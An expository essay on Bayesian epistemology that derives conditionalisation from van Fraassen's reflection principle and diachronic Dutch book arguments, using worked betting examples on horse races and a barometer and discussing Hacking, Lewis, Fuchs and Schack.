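# Deriving Bayesian conditionalisation from the reflection principle and prior betting commitments

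## Credences as prices, and why they do not settle later beliefs

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of the theory of knowledge that treats belief as a matter of degree. A person's credence in a proposition is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). She also has conditional credences. For example, she may think a horse is unlikely to win in general but quite likely to win given that the ground is wet. Bayesians hold that when she learns the ground is wet, her new credence in a win should equal her earlier credence in a win given wet ground. They call this rule conditionalisation.

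An example from Horowitz's *Plans, Learning, and Deferring* (2025) shows the appeal of conditionalisation. A parent buys one of three pets: a green lizard, a red salamander or a spotted salamander. Someone who then learns only that the parent bought a salamander should be about 50% confident that it is the red one, which is how confident she would have been beforehand in red given salamander. But people change their minds, sometimes for good reason, so it takes an argument to show that an earlier conditional credence should determine a later credence.

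Conditionalisation is the Bayesian rule for learning. Bayesians defend their other rules with arguments about bets at a single time, but these arguments do not establish conditionalisation. One proposal for deriving it adds a principle about a person's present opinion of her own future credences, and a bet she commits to now.

### Prices that fit together

*Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (Fuchs and Schack, 2018) treats a credence as a price. An agent with credence p in a proposition E regards $p as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if E is true and nothing otherwise, meaning that she would as readily sell the ticket at that price as buy it. In *Subjective Probability*, Jeffrey (2004) gives the example of someone who thinks $1 is just the right price for a ticket worth $10 if there was once life on Mars. That person has a credence of 0.1 that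 there was. Jeffrey concedes that nobody may live to cash such a ticket, but he replies that prices plausibly do represent some credences, such as those about sporting contests and lotteries, and that the laws of probability ought to be the same for planets as for ball games.

Suppose that on Thursday an agent sets prices at which she will buy or sell two tickets on Saturday's race. One pays $1 if a certain mare wins (E), and the other pays $1 if the mare does not win (not E). If her prices are $0.30 for E and $0.80 for not E, a bookmaker can sell her both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one will pay, so she loses $0.10 whichever horse wins. If her prices are instead $0.30 and $0.60, a bookmaker can buy both tickets from her for $0.90 and collect $1, so she again loses $0.10. She avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to exactly $1.

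A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by an agent's own credences but together are certain to lose her money. It is synchronic if she makes all the bets at the same time. An agent is coherent at a time if nobody can make a synchronic Dutch book against her then.

Similar reasoning yields the ordinary rules of probability. Her prices must lie between 0 and 1, because a price below 0 means that she would pay someone to take a ticket off her hands, and a price above 1 is more than the ticket can return. Her price for a ticket on anything she is certain of must be 1. If she believes that two propositions exclude each other, her price for a ticket on "one or the other" must be the sum of her prices for the two separate tickets. Breaking these rules exposes her to a Dutch book. Conversely, an agent whose prices obey them is safe from every Dutch book made of finitely many bets, a result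 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits to independent proofs by Lehman and Kemeny in 1955.

Jeffrey thinks the money lost to the bookmaker only illustrates the agent's inconsistency. A ticket on "one or the other" and the pair of separate tickets are the same contract under two descriptions, so an agent who prices them differently is valuing one thing at two prices. This reading is the helpful one for the problem of learning, because much of that problem depends on which contracts are really the same and when the agent prices them.

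### A ticket with a refund

Let D be the proposition that it rains on Friday night. A conditional ticket on E given D pays $1 if E and D are both true, pays nothing if D is true and E is false, and refunds its price if D is false. The agent's conditional credence, written P0(E|D), is the price she now regards as fair for this ticket. The subscript 0 marks the time as Thursday.

In an argument taken from the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, Jeffrey works out what that price, c, must be by combining two simpler tickets that together give the same payoffs. Ticket A pays $1 if E and D are both true. Ticket B pays $c if D is false.

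| What happens | Conditional ticket | Ticket A | Ticket B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, and the mare wins | $1 | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Rain, and the mare loses | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| No rain | $c | $0 | $c | $c |

The conditional ticket and the pair A and B pay the same in every case, so a coherent agent gives them the same price. Ticket A costs P0(E and D). Ticket B pays $c and not a whole dollar, so it costs c times her price for a dollar ticket on "not D". Weiss (2026), in *Redesigning Quantum Theory*, justifies this scaling by the same kind of comparison: ten tickets that pay ten cents each are together worth one ticket that pays a dollar, and similar reasoning covers any other fraction. So

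c = P0(E and D) + c × P0(not D).

Since P0(not D) is 1 − P0(D), the right-hand side is P0(E and D) + c − c × P0(D). Cancelling c from both sides and putting P0(E|D) back in its place gives

P0(E and D) = P0(E|D) × P0(D).

If the agent gives D positive credence, she can divide by it to get the ratio rule: P0(E|D) = P0(E and D) / P0(D).

If her price is $0.40 for rain and $0.20 for rain together with a win, her price for the conditional ticket should be $0.50. If it is $0.60 instead, a bookmaker can sell her that ticket and buy ticket A from her for $0.20 and ticket B for $0.36. Ticket B now pays $0.60 if there is no rain, so its price is 0.60 × $0.60 = $0.36. She owes on tickets A and B whatever she collects on the conditional ticket. She has paid $0.60 and received $0.56, so she loses $0.04 whatever the weather and whoever wins.

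Many textbooks present the ratio rule as the definition of conditional probability, but Jeffrey denies that it is a definition. People judge that a coin would have an even chance of landing heads given that someone tosses it, without having any particular credence that someone will, so there is nothing to divide by. Fuchs and Schack likewise treat the rule as a theorem that connects independently defined prices. The argument for conditionalisation draws on this point, because if a conditional credence is the price of a ticket in its own right, then an agent who has one is already committed to a trade.

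### The ratio, the plan and the act

Conditionalisation can now have its exact form. Let τ be a later time, and Pτ(E) the agent's credence in E at that time. If between 0 and τ she learns D and nothing more, she should set

Pτ(E) = P0(E|D).

The words "nothing more" matter because if she hears about the rain and also hears that the jockey has broken a wrist, she should use her credence given both pieces of news. If she learns on Saturday morning only that it rained, her price for a plain ticket on the mare should rise from $0.30 to $0.50.

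The ratio rule is often confused with a plan to conditionalise and with conditionalising itself. The rule relates the agent's Thursday prices to one another, and the ticket argument proves it. A plan to conditionalise is an intention, which she may also have on Thursday, to adopt the matching conditional credence for each thing she might learn. Her Thursday prices can be coherent even if she has no such plan, or if she intends to drop to $0.35 if it rains. Conditionalising happens on Saturday, and she may do it without having planned to, or fail to do it despite having planned to.

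Much recent work concentrates on the plan, or on what some philosophers call a policy or a disposition, because an agent has it at a single time. As Horowitz notes, getting from there to a rule about change over time takes a further norm, one of following through. (Horowitz also doubts that "plan" is the right word. On the natural way of judging plans, by how accurate the resulting beliefs would be if the agent carried them out, conditionalisation can come out as a bad plan, even though it is a good disposition to have.)

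### Hacking's observation

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that the betting arguments do not compel anyone to update by conditionalisation. Fuchs and Schack explain that every credence in the derivation of the ratio rule is a price at time 0. The derivation therefore does not include Pτ(E), the credence in E at the later time τ.

Suppose the agent learns on Saturday that it rained, and nothing more, and prices the ticket on the mare at $0.35. Her Thursday prices satisfied all the rules, and her Saturday prices do too, provided that she now prices a ticket on "not E" at $0.65 and her other prices also satisfy the rules. A bookmaker who deals with her on only one of those days cannot make a Dutch book against her.

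Once it has rained, the refund clause no longer applies, and the conditional ticket she bought on Thursday for $0.50 pays exactly what a plain ticket on E pays. She would now sell that plain ticket for $0.35. This is not the inconsistency Jeffrey describes, because she set the two prices at different times, and people can revalue what they own without contradicting themselves. If she does sell, she loses $0.15 on the two trades. Nobody could have arranged that loss on Thursday from Thursday's prices for rain and the race, because none of those prices concerns what she will charge on Saturday.

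The ticket's terms depend only on whether D is true, not on whether the agent learns it, though the phrase "given D" can suggest "once I have learned D". If it rains while she is asleep and she goes to the races without hearing of it, her bet still stands. P0(E|D) is the value she places, while still ignorant about D, on a contract whose payoff depends on D. It does not settle what she will believe after learning D. Fuchs and Schack believe that she can sometimes have good reason to depart from the earlier figure, as when a physicist notices that the experimental data spell out the binary digits of π.

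Letting the bookmaker trade on both days is not enough either. David Lewis devised a betting strategy that does this, which Paul Teller published in 1973, and philosophers have often cited it as the proof that Hacking found missing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bas van Fraassen replied that the bookmaker can guarantee a profit only if the agent has committed herself in advance to departing from conditionalisation in a particular way. If she decides on $0.35 only on Saturday, there is no plan for the bookmaker to exploit on Thursday. Lewis's strategy therefore counts against certain plans to depart from conditionalisation, but not against the departure itself. Weiss (2026) still concludes, as Hacking did, that without further assumptions no coherence argument compels the update.

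### The argument in outline

The solution is to let the agent bet now on propositions about her future prices. On Thursday she can have a credence about what her credence will be on Saturday, and her Thursday credence is a price like any other. Let Q be the proposition that Pτ(E) = q, for some number q. The argument has four steps, and only the last takes place at τ.

1. Reflection. Van Fraassen's reflection principle is that P0(E|Q) = q, whenever the agent gives Q positive credence: her credence in E now, given that her future credence in it will be q, should itself be q.
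2. A link between evidence and future credence. The agent is sure that she will learn exactly one item on a list of possible pieces of evidence, and that each item would lead her to a different credence in E. If D is the item that leads to q, she is sure that D and Q are either both true or both false. Her credence in E given D is then the same as her credence in E given Q, so P0(E|D) = q.
3. A conditional-ticket commitment. Because a conditional credence is a ticket price, she stands ready now to pay q for a ticket on E that refunds its price unless D is true.
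4. Follow-through. D arrives, and she does what she was sure she would do, which is to adopt q as her credence in E. Her new credence Pτ(E) is therefore equal to P0(E|D), as conditionalisation requires.

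## How betting on one's own future prices yields the reflection principle

Fuchs and Schack lead up to the reflection principle with the example of a man who trades shares. He buys 500 shares at $20 each, which he thinks is a fair price. Overnight his view of the market changes, and the next day he sells them all at $18, which he now thinks is fair. He has lost $1,000, but he has not been irrational, because each day he traded at a price he thought fair, and by selling he cut his losses.

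Now suppose that when he buys, he is already certain that tomorrow he will think $18 the fair price. Paying $20 is then foolish, because he knows he will be willing to sell the shares for $2 less. Paying any other price above $18 is foolish for the same reason, and so is selling below $18, since tomorrow he would be willing to buy the shares back for more. The only sensible price for him today is therefore $18. The trades are the same in both stories, but in the second they are foolish because of what he believes today about his own prices tomorrow.

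The same reasoning applies to tickets. If an agent is certain on Thursday that she will price a ticket on E at q on Saturday, she should price it at q on Thursday too. In symbols, if P0(Pτ(E) = q) = 1, then P0(E) = q. But people are seldom certain of their own future prices, especially when they expect to learn something in the meantime, so a useful principle has to cover an agent who considers q one of several possible prices.

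### The principle and the three trades

As before, let Q be the proposition that Pτ(E) = q. Van Fraassen's reflection principle is

P0(E|Q) = q, whenever P0(Q) is greater than 0.

The ticket is conditional on the agent's own Saturday price. If that price is q, the ticket she bought on Thursday stands; otherwise, she gets her money back. Reflection requires her to regard q as the fair price for this ticket. The restriction to positive credence matters little in practice. If she quotes prices in whole cents, there are only 101 possible Saturday prices, and she must give at least one of them positive credence.

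In a new example, E is the proposition that a grey gelding wins a later race. On Thursday the agent thinks it 40% likely that her Saturday price for a ticket on the gelding will be $0.60, so P0(Q) = 0.4 and q = 0.60. But she prices the conditional ticket on E given Q at $0.75, which means she thinks that if she ends up at 60%, she will be underrating the horse. She may know that she turns gloomy on race days. Philosophers disagree about whether such a reason can justify breaking the principle.

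Fuchs and Schack argue that the agent is open to a diachronic Dutch book. By their standard, this means that each trade is fair by her credences when she makes it, and that she is already sure of a net loss at the earlier of the two times. Let d = P0(E|Q) − q be the amount by which she departs from reflection, and suppose first that d is positive. The bookmaker offers her three trades.

1. On Thursday she buys, for P0(E|Q), the conditional ticket on E given Q.
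2. On Thursday she also buys, for P0(Q) × d/2, a ticket that pays d/2 if Q is true.
3. On Saturday, if Q is true, she sells for q a plain ticket that pays $1 if E is true.

Suppose Q turns out to be true. The conditional ticket is now as good as a plain ticket on E, and she has just sold one of those. Whatever she collects on one she owes on the other, and the result of the race makes no difference to her. She paid P0(E|Q) and received q, a loss of d. The side ticket brings in d/2, and it cost her P0(Q) × d/2. Her net result is

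−d + d/2 − P0(Q) × d/2 = −(1 + P0(Q)) × d/2.

If Q is false, she gets back what she paid for the conditional ticket, and there is no trade on Saturday. The side ticket is worthless, so her net result is −P0(Q) × d/2. Since d and P0(Q) are both positive, she loses money whether Q is true or false.

For the gelding, d is $0.15. The side ticket pays 7.5 cents and costs 0.4 × 7.5 = 3 cents.

| Trade | If her Saturday price is $0.60 | If it is anything else |
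|---|---|---|
| Conditional ticket, bought for 75 cents | −75 cents, and she collects $1 if the gelding wins | 0 (refund) |
| Side ticket, bought for 3 cents | +4.5 cents | −3 cents |
| Plain ticket, sold on Saturday for 60 cents | +60 cents, and she owes $1 if the gelding wins | no trade |
| Total | −10.5 cents | −3 cents |

The case where P0(E|Q) is less than q works in the same way, but the direction of the side bet needs care. Suppose the agent prices the conditional ticket at $0.45, again with q = 0.60 and P0(Q) = 0.4. She sells the conditional ticket on Thursday for 45 cents, and if Q is true she buys a plain ticket on Saturday for 60 cents, losing 15 cents on the pair. Fuchs and Schack obtain this case by reversing the signs of all the transactions, which is correct as long as d keeps its sign. Here d is −$0.15, and selling a ticket that pays −7.5 cents is the same as buying one that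 pays 7.5 cents. She therefore still buys the side ticket for 3 cents, and she again loses 10.5 cents if Q is true and 3 cents if Q is false. If she sold the side ticket instead, she would gain 3 cents whenever Q was false, and there would be no Dutch book.

Unlike Lewis's betting strategy, this one does not depend on how the agent reaches her Saturday price or whether she planned it in advance, because the bookmaker has written that price into the terms of the ticket. He asks her to sell at q only if q is the price she then considers fair, and in that case she is willing to sell by definition. He does have to be able to tell on Saturday whether Q is true.

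### What the side bet adds

Without the second trade, the agent in the example loses 15 cents if Q is true and breaks even if Q is false. This is not a Dutch book as defined earlier, because she avoids a loss if Q is false. Weiss otherwise follows Fuchs and Schack closely but leaves out the second trade, and concludes that an agent who breaks reflection faces a sure loss conditional on Q. Fuchs and Schack use the same reasoning only as a preliminary argument and say that it is not a full proof.

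With the side ticket, the agent loses money whatever price she arrives at on Saturday. Suppose she held only the conditional ticket and could move her price from $0.60 to $0.61. That would make Q false, so the bookmaker would have to refund her 75 cents and she would break even. If she also held the side ticket, the same move would cost her 3 cents.

The side bet does this without increasing the expected loss. By her Thursday credences, the expected loss is 0.4 × 15 = 6 cents with two trades and 0.4 × 10.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 6 cents with three. The two are equal because she buys the side ticket at her own fair price, so it only moves part of the loss from the case where Q is true to the case where Q is false. The 6 cents come from the sale on Saturday. She will think that sale fair when she makes it, but on Thursday she thinks a ticket on the gelding is worth 75 cents if Q is true, which is the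 only case in which she will sell it for 60.

The side ticket need not pay d/2. If it pays s instead, she loses P0(Q) × s when Q is false and d − (1 − P0(Q)) × s when Q is true. Both are losses as long as s is more than 0 and less than d/(1 − P0(Q)), which is 25 cents in the example. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets s equal to d, which makes the loss the same in both cases.

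That version also replaces the conditional ticket with two simpler ones, as Jeffrey did in deriving the ratio rule. The agent pays 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if E and Q are both true, 45 cents for a ticket worth 75 cents if Q is false, and 6 cents for a side ticket worth 15 cents if Q is true, for a total of 81 cents. If Q is false, she collects 75 cents. If Q is true, she collects 15 cents on the side ticket and 60 cents for the plain ticket she sells on Saturday, which also makes 75 cents, and any winnings on the first ticket go to the buyer of the plain one. She loses 6 cents in every case. Refusing to trade in conditional tickets would therefore not protect her if she is willing to buy the simpler tickets that replace them.

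The formulas also show why the principle requires P0(Q) to be positive. If she gives Q zero credence, the side ticket costs nothing, so she loses nothing when Q is false. If P0(Q) = 1, as for the share trader who is certain of tomorrow's price, the loss (1 + P0(Q)) × d/2 equals d.

The derivation has four premises beyond the ordinary rules for prices at a single time:

- An agent can bet on her own future credences. Q is the condition of one ticket and the subject of another.
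- Money keeps its value between the two times. Fuchs and Schack assume an interest rate of zero, so that a dollar received on Saturday exactly offsets a dollar spent on Thursday.
- Bets that are fair one by one are also fair in combination.
- At the later time the agent will trade at the prices that her credences then set.

### Today's price as an average of tomorrow's

Reflection concerns one possible future price at a time. If the agent lists all the prices she might have on Saturday, a simple consequence follows for her plain credence in E. Call the possible prices q1, q2 and so on, and let Q1, Q2 and so on be the corresponding propositions about her Saturday price. Exactly one of these propositions will be true. By the ordinary rules for prices at a single time,

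P0(E) = P0(Q1) × P0(E|Q1) + P0(Q2) × P0(E|Q2) + …

Reflection allows her to replace P0(E|Q1) with q1, P0(E|Q2) with q2, and so on down the list:

P0(E) = P0(Q1) × q1 + P0(Q2) × q2 + …

This is the expectation form of reflection, which requires her current credence to equal the average of her possible later credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose her prices for the gelding satisfy reflection, and on Thursday she gives credence 0.5 to a Saturday price of $0.20, 0.4 to $0.60 and 0.1 to $0.90. Her Thursday price is then $0.10 + $0.24 + $0.09 = $0.43. She is sure that her price will change by Saturday, since $0.43 is not one of the three possible prices. Reflection allows this, but she cannot think that the price might rise without also thinking that it might fall.

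A shorter argument, with no side bet, also yields the expectation form. It uses a contract that pays, on Saturday, whatever sum she then regards as the fair price of a ticket on E. On Thursday she should value this contract at 43 cents, because it is equivalent to three tickets, one paying 20 cents if Q1 is true, one paying 60 cents if Q2 is true and one paying 90 cents if Q3 is true. If her Thursday price for a ticket on E is 50 cents, the bookmaker sells her that ticket for 50 cents and buys the contract from her for 43. On Saturday she sells the ticket at the price she then thinks fair and pays the bookmaker the same sum under the contract. She loses 7 cents whatever that price is. If her Thursday price is below 43 cents, the bookmaker reverses each trade.

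For a single proposition E, the expectation form is weaker than reflection. Suppose an agent is equally confident that her Saturday credence in E will be 0.2 and that it will be 0.6, and her present credence is 0.4, as the expectation form requires. She might still believe that E has a chance of 0.6 if her Saturday credence is 0.2, and a chance of 0.2 if it is 0.6. These chances also average 0.4, but she violates reflection at both prices, and the three-trade book works against her at either one.

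The expectation form yields reflection if the agent applies it to every proposition and is sure that on Saturday she will know her own prices. If Q is true, she will know on Saturday that it is, and will price a ticket on "E and Q" at q, just as she prices a ticket on E. If Q is false, she will price the ticket on "E and Q" at zero. The expectation form then gives P0(E and Q) = P0(Q) × q, and dividing by P0(Q) gives reflection. The argument for conditionalisation needs reflection itself, because it depends on the one future credence that a particular piece of evidence would produce, and the expectation form gives only an average over all her possible future credences.

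For coherence over time, both versions require only that today's price equal the average of the prices the agent may hold later, and she can adjust either one to meet this requirement. In *Quantum Dynamics Happens Only on Paper*, DeBrota, Fuchs and Schack (2023) compare her to a futures trader, who buys and sells today knowing that she will still be in the market when the contracts mature. If she expects only to follow the public news until then, she would naturally set today's price by averaging her possible later prices. But she could also fix today's price first and make the later ones fit it, though she might have to do something as drastic as leaking inside information.

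DeBrota and colleagues also consider what happens if events change the agent's world so much that her Saturday price is one she never listed. They say this does not matter, because on Thursday she did all she could to protect her money from the position she was in. They take the principle to be about time 0, here Thursday, alone. Although the three-trade book includes a sale on Saturday, it exposes a mismatch between two opinions she holds on Thursday: how likely the gelding is to win given a certain Saturday price, and what that price is.

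### Goldstein, Shafer and van Fraassen

Fuchs and Schack credit the expectation form to Michael Goldstein and Glenn Shafer, who both published in 1983, and the reflection principle to van Fraassen, who published it in 1984. Goldstein's paper, published in a statistics journal, is titled *The Prevision of a Prevision*. Weiss explains that "prevision" is de Finetti's word for the fair price of an uncertain quantity, so the title describes the contract in the shorter argument above, where a price is set now on a price to be set later.

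In *A subjective interpretation of conditional probability*, Shafer (1983) wanted to explain what conditional probabilities mean for someone who treats probability as personal belief. He assumed that a person has probabilities for how her information and her probabilities may change. In a passage that Fuchs and Schack quote, his subject is what a person "believes about how these beliefs will change", rather than how they should change or how they will. This idea guides Fuchs and Schack's own paper, and it explains why they can accept reflection and still agree with Hacking.

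Van Fraassen published a four-page discussion of Shafer's work in the same issue of the *Journal of Philosophical Logic*. Later, in *Belief and the Will* (1984), he proposed the reflection principle as a rule for deliberating about one's future opinions and gave the diachronic Dutch book argument. In the view of DeBrota and colleagues, that argument put the theory of personal belief change into its definitive form.

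Van Fraassen came to rely less on the Dutch book argument for reflection. Critics objected to that argument, to the assumption that opinions come as precise numbers, and above all to the principle's consequences for people who expect their judgement to be temporarily impaired. In his reply, van Fraassen (1995) generalised his treatment of opinion and said that his new argument would not use Dutch books. So one can accept reflection without accepting the Dutch book argument for it. The step from reflection to conditionalisation uses the equation P0(E|Q) = q, and it works the same way whichever argument convinced the agent of that equation.

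## From reflection to conditionalisation through conditional tickets

Reflection sets the price of a ticket whose condition is a fact about the agent herself, namely what she will charge on Saturday. Conditionalisation concerns tickets whose condition is a piece of evidence. Deriving conditionalisation from reflection therefore requires that she can replace Q with D in a ticket's terms without changing its price. Fuchs and Schack show that she can do this if each thing she might learn would lead her to a different future credence.

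Suppose the agent will read a barometer on Saturday morning, and let E now be the proposition that it rains that afternoon. On Thursday she is sure that the barometer will show exactly one of three readings (high, middling or low) and that she will see which. She is also sure that a high reading will change her credence in rain to 0.2, a middling one to 0.5 and a low one to 0.9.

The three readings form an evidence partition, meaning that she is sure she will learn exactly one of them. They also match her possible future credences one to one, so anyone who knows either the reading or her credence can work out the other.

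### Replacing the future credence with the evidence

Let D be any one of the readings, q the credence it leads to, and Q the proposition that Pτ(E) = q. Because of the match, she is sure on Thursday that D and Q are either both true or both false. The derivation is then a single line:

P0(E|D) = P0(E|D and Q) = P0(E|Q) = q.

Each equals sign needs its own justification, and the low reading, with q = 0.9, can serve as the example.

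**P0(E|D) = P0(E|D and Q)** because she is sure that if the barometer reads low, her Saturday credence in rain will be 0.9. Suppose she can buy two conditional tickets on rain. The first refunds its price unless the barometer reads low, and the second refunds its price unless the barometer reads low and her Saturday credence is 0.9. They can pay differently only if the barometer reads low and her credence is not 0.9. She gives that combination zero credence, so she would pay nothing for a ticket on it, and coherence at a single time requires her to price the two conditional tickets equally.

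**P0(E|D and Q) = P0(E|Q)** because she is sure that only a low reading would bring her to 0.9. A ticket conditional on Q alone stands whenever her Saturday credence is 0.9. Adding D to the condition makes a difference only if she reaches 0.9 without a low reading, and she is certain that she will not. This is the only step that requires different readings to lead to different credences. If a middling reading also led to 0.9, the ticket on Q would stand after either reading, and its price could be a weighted average of two different prices, one for each reading.

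**P0(E|Q) = q.** This follows from reflection, which applies because she gives Q positive credence. She thinks the barometer may read low, and she is sure that Q will be true if it does.

Fuchs and Schack attribute the first two equalities to "standard synchronic logic", the ordinary rules for credences at one time. Every credence in the line has the subscript 0. Reflection is the only principle used here that connects Thursday's prices with Saturday's, and it can do so only because the agent is certain how she will respond to each reading.

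Therefore P0(E|D) = q, which is a betting commitment because a conditional credence is a ticket price. On Thursday she is willing to pay $0.90 for a ticket that pays $1 if the barometer reads low and it rains, pays nothing if the barometer reads low and it stays dry, and refunds the $0.90 if the barometer reads anything else. The terms of this ticket do not refer to her credences, so a bookmaker can settle it by checking only the barometer and the sky.

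Nothing has yet happened on Saturday. Suppose that Saturday comes, the barometer reads low, and the agent does what she was sure she would do, which is to adopt a credence of 0.9. The same number q is now both her new credence and her old conditional one:

Pτ(E) = q = P0(E|D).

This is conditionalisation. The last step depends on what she actually does, and her Thursday coherence does not force her to take it.

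Someone who conditionalises usually starts with a conditional credence and gets her new credence from it. This derivation instead starts with the new credence she expects to have and requires her conditional credence to match it. But as with reflection, an agent who finds a mismatch may correct either credence. If she has a firm opinion about how often rain follows a low reading, she would naturally keep that and change what she intends to believe on Saturday.

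### Pricing the barometer tickets

Suppose that on Thursday the agent gives credence 0.5 to a high reading, 0.3 to a middling one and 0.2 to a low one. The derivation gives the price of each conditional ticket. Multiplying that price by her credence in the corresponding reading gives her credence that she will see that reading and that it will rain.

| Reading | Thursday credence in the reading | Saturday credence in rain | Thursday price of a ticket on rain given the reading | Thursday credence in the reading and rain |
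|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 | 0.2 | $0.20 | 0.10 |
| Middling | 0.3 | 0.5 | $0.50 | 0.15 |
| Low | 0.2 | 0.9 | $0.90 | 0.18 |

The last column adds up to 0.43, so her present credence in rain should be 0.43. (It is a coincidence that the gelding's price was also 43 cents.)

Building each conditional ticket from two simple ones, as Jeffrey did, gives the same prices: 18 + 72 = 90 cents for the low reading, 15 + 35 = 50 cents for the middle one and 10 + 10 = 20 cents for the high one.

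These prices fit her plans for Saturday, because buying all three conditional tickets on Thursday always leaves her in the same position as if she had waited and paid her Saturday price for a plain ticket. The set costs her $1.60, and on Saturday she gets refunds on the two tickets whose readings did not occur. If the barometer reads low, she gets back 70 cents and holds a ticket on rain that has cost her 90 cents. If it reads high, she gets back $1.40, and the same ticket has cost her 20 cents.

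### A settled response to one piece of evidence

Fuchs and Schack also give a more direct argument, which assumes less. The agent no longer needs a complete list of readings or a one-to-one match. She needs to give a single piece of evidence D positive credence, expect to find out whether D is true, and be certain what she will believe if it is:

P0(Pτ(E) = q | D) = 1.

For example, she may be certain that her credence in rain would be 0.2 after a high reading but have no idea what it would be after the other readings. One of them might also lead to a credence of 0.2.

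The bookmaker offers her the same three trades that he used against someone who breaks reflection, with D in place of Q. Suppose her price for the ticket on rain given a high reading is $0.30, but she is certain that a high reading would make her credence in rain 0.2. She loses 7.5 cents if the reading is high and 2.5 cents if it is not. She avoids a sure loss only if her conditional price is q, so again P0(E|D) = q.

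She is no longer willing by definition to make Saturday's trade, because the bookmaker asks her to sell at 20 cents whenever the barometer reads high, whatever she then thinks the ticket is worth. If she has changed her mind by then, she can refuse and spoil his plan. Fuchs and Schack can still call her incoherent, because their definition of incoherence requires only that she be sure on Thursday that she will lose, and on Thursday she is certain that she will think the sale fair. A bystander who knows she is fickle might reasonably bet that she will escape the loss.

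The bookmaker also needs different information. He can read the barometer on Saturday without finding out what she believes, but he has to know on Thursday what a high reading would lead her to believe, because otherwise he cannot tell which side of each trade to offer. Van Fraassen found this weakness in Lewis's betting strategy. In *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Childers, Majer and Milne (2021) suggest avoiding it in networks of laboratories that rely on one another's results by treating an announced updating rule as part of what makes a laboratory well behaved. That requirement is sensible for laboratories that have to coordinate, but a private person with a barometer has no obligation to announce a rule.

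Fuchs and Schack equate adopting a strategy for D with being certain that one will respond to D in that way, but the two are different. People often make plans that they are not certain of keeping, and they can be certain how they will react without having planned it, as when an agent knows that a high reading always makes her complacent. The three trades depend only on the certainty, so they work against an agent who merely predicts her response and fail against one who has a firm plan but thinks she might not carry it out.

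### Lewis's two equivalences

The direct argument is older than the one through reflection. Lewis (1999), in *Why conditionalize?*, recalls that he wrote his version in 1972 as a course handout. He thought the argument was well known, but he could not find it in print and had to reconstruct it. Teller's 1973 article then became the standard source.

Lewis divides the argument into two halves, and in each he argues that a conditional bet has the same outcome as something else, whatever happens. In one half, the equivalent is a pair of unconditional bets. This comparison gave the ratio rule, and it concerns prices at a single time.

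The other half is that a conditional bet is equivalent to a plan to buy or sell later, depending on what evidence arrives. Suppose the agent plans to buy a plain ticket on rain on Saturday if the barometer reads high, and otherwise to do nothing. If she expects to pay 20 cents for it, buying a conditional ticket for 20 cents on Thursday would have the same outcome as the plan. The table shows what happens if she prices the conditional ticket at 30 cents instead.

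| What happens | Conditional ticket, bought on Thursday for 30 cents | Plan to buy a plain ticket on Saturday for 20 cents if the reading is high |
|---|---|---|
| High reading, rain | +70 cents | +80 cents |
| High reading, no rain | −30 cents | −20 cents |
| Any other reading | 0 | 0 |

The conditional ticket leaves her 10 cents worse off after a high reading, because she pays 30 cents for something she is certain she could get for 20. Otherwise it has no effect. The bookmaker's three trades exploit this difference in price. The direct argument in Fuchs and Schack is therefore Lewis's second equivalence, with the agent's plan restated as a present certainty about her future credence.

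Together, the two equivalences mean that the price in the plan must agree with the prices of the simple tickets, so the bookmaker can leave out the conditional ticket. Childers and colleagues prove their version this way by taking the three bets that enforce the ratio rule and replacing the conditional bet with a bet at the agent's updated price. The earlier algebra still works with trivial changes.

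Lewis published the handout because Teller's article seemed to leave some readers wondering why a person should conditionalise on the whole of her new evidence, "no more and no less". The equivalence between the conditional ticket and a plan suggests the answer, because it holds only if the ticket's condition is true in exactly the cases where the plan calls for a trade at a given price.

Suppose the agent will also see a weather vane on Saturday. Her credence in rain will be 0.3 if she sees a high reading and a west wind, and 0.1 if she sees a high reading and an east wind. Given a high reading, she thinks the two winds equally likely, so on Thursday she values the ticket on rain given a high reading at 20 cents. But she will never trade at that price on Saturday, because by then she will have seen the vane. To match a later trade, the ticket's condition must include the wind as well as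 the barometer reading. She values the ticket at 30 cents if the condition is a high reading and a west wind, and at 10 cents if it is a high reading and an east wind.

A condition can also include more than she will learn. If the ticket is conditional on both a high reading and a storm far out at sea that she will not hear about, she cannot make her Saturday trades depend on the storm. She would buy a plain ticket after every high reading, even when there was no storm and her conditional ticket was refunded.

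The argument through reflection deals with this question in its assumptions. If the agent is certain that learning D will lead her to credence q in E, she is also certain that nothing else she learns along with D will move that credence away from q. She may notice other things on Saturday, such as the colour of the barometer's case, as long as she is sure they won't change her credence in rain.

A Dutch book against people who break a rule would be a poor reason to follow it if people who followed it could be Dutch-booked too. Childers and colleagues therefore prove the converse, crediting the proof in essence to Brian Skyrms. If an agent has announced that she will conditionalise and does so, no finite set of bets at the two times can guarantee her a loss.

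The proof applies the equivalence in reverse, replacing planned trades with conditional tickets. Suppose the bookmaker plans to sell her a ticket on rain for 90 cents on Saturday if the barometer reads low. Because she conditionalises, the outcome is the same as if he had sold her the conditional ticket for 90 cents on Thursday. We can replace every Saturday trade with a Thursday trade this way, so all the bets are at her coherent Thursday prices. By her own credences, each bet then has an expected gain of zero, and so does the whole set. A set of bets that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected gain, so this set cannot be a Dutch book.

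### What reflection adds and what it costs

The one-to-one match already includes what the direct argument needs, which is the agent's certainty that D would lead her to q. The match also requires her to be certain that nothing else would lead her to q. So if both arguments rest on Dutch books, the one through reflection requires more to reach the same equation. In that case it isn't needed to prove the equation, and its value must lie in something other than that proof.

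One advantage is that a person can accept reflection without relying on a betting argument. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, suspects that such arguments rest on too simple a theory of decision. He instead considers a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the six o'clock news and will revise the forecast overnight. Someone studies the forecaster's procedures and finds that the morning forecast will put the chance below 20% whatever data come in. Van Fraassen says that the evening forecast is clearly defective, and that a forecaster who cares about the job could not be content with it. He could design bets to take the forecaster's money but sees no need to.

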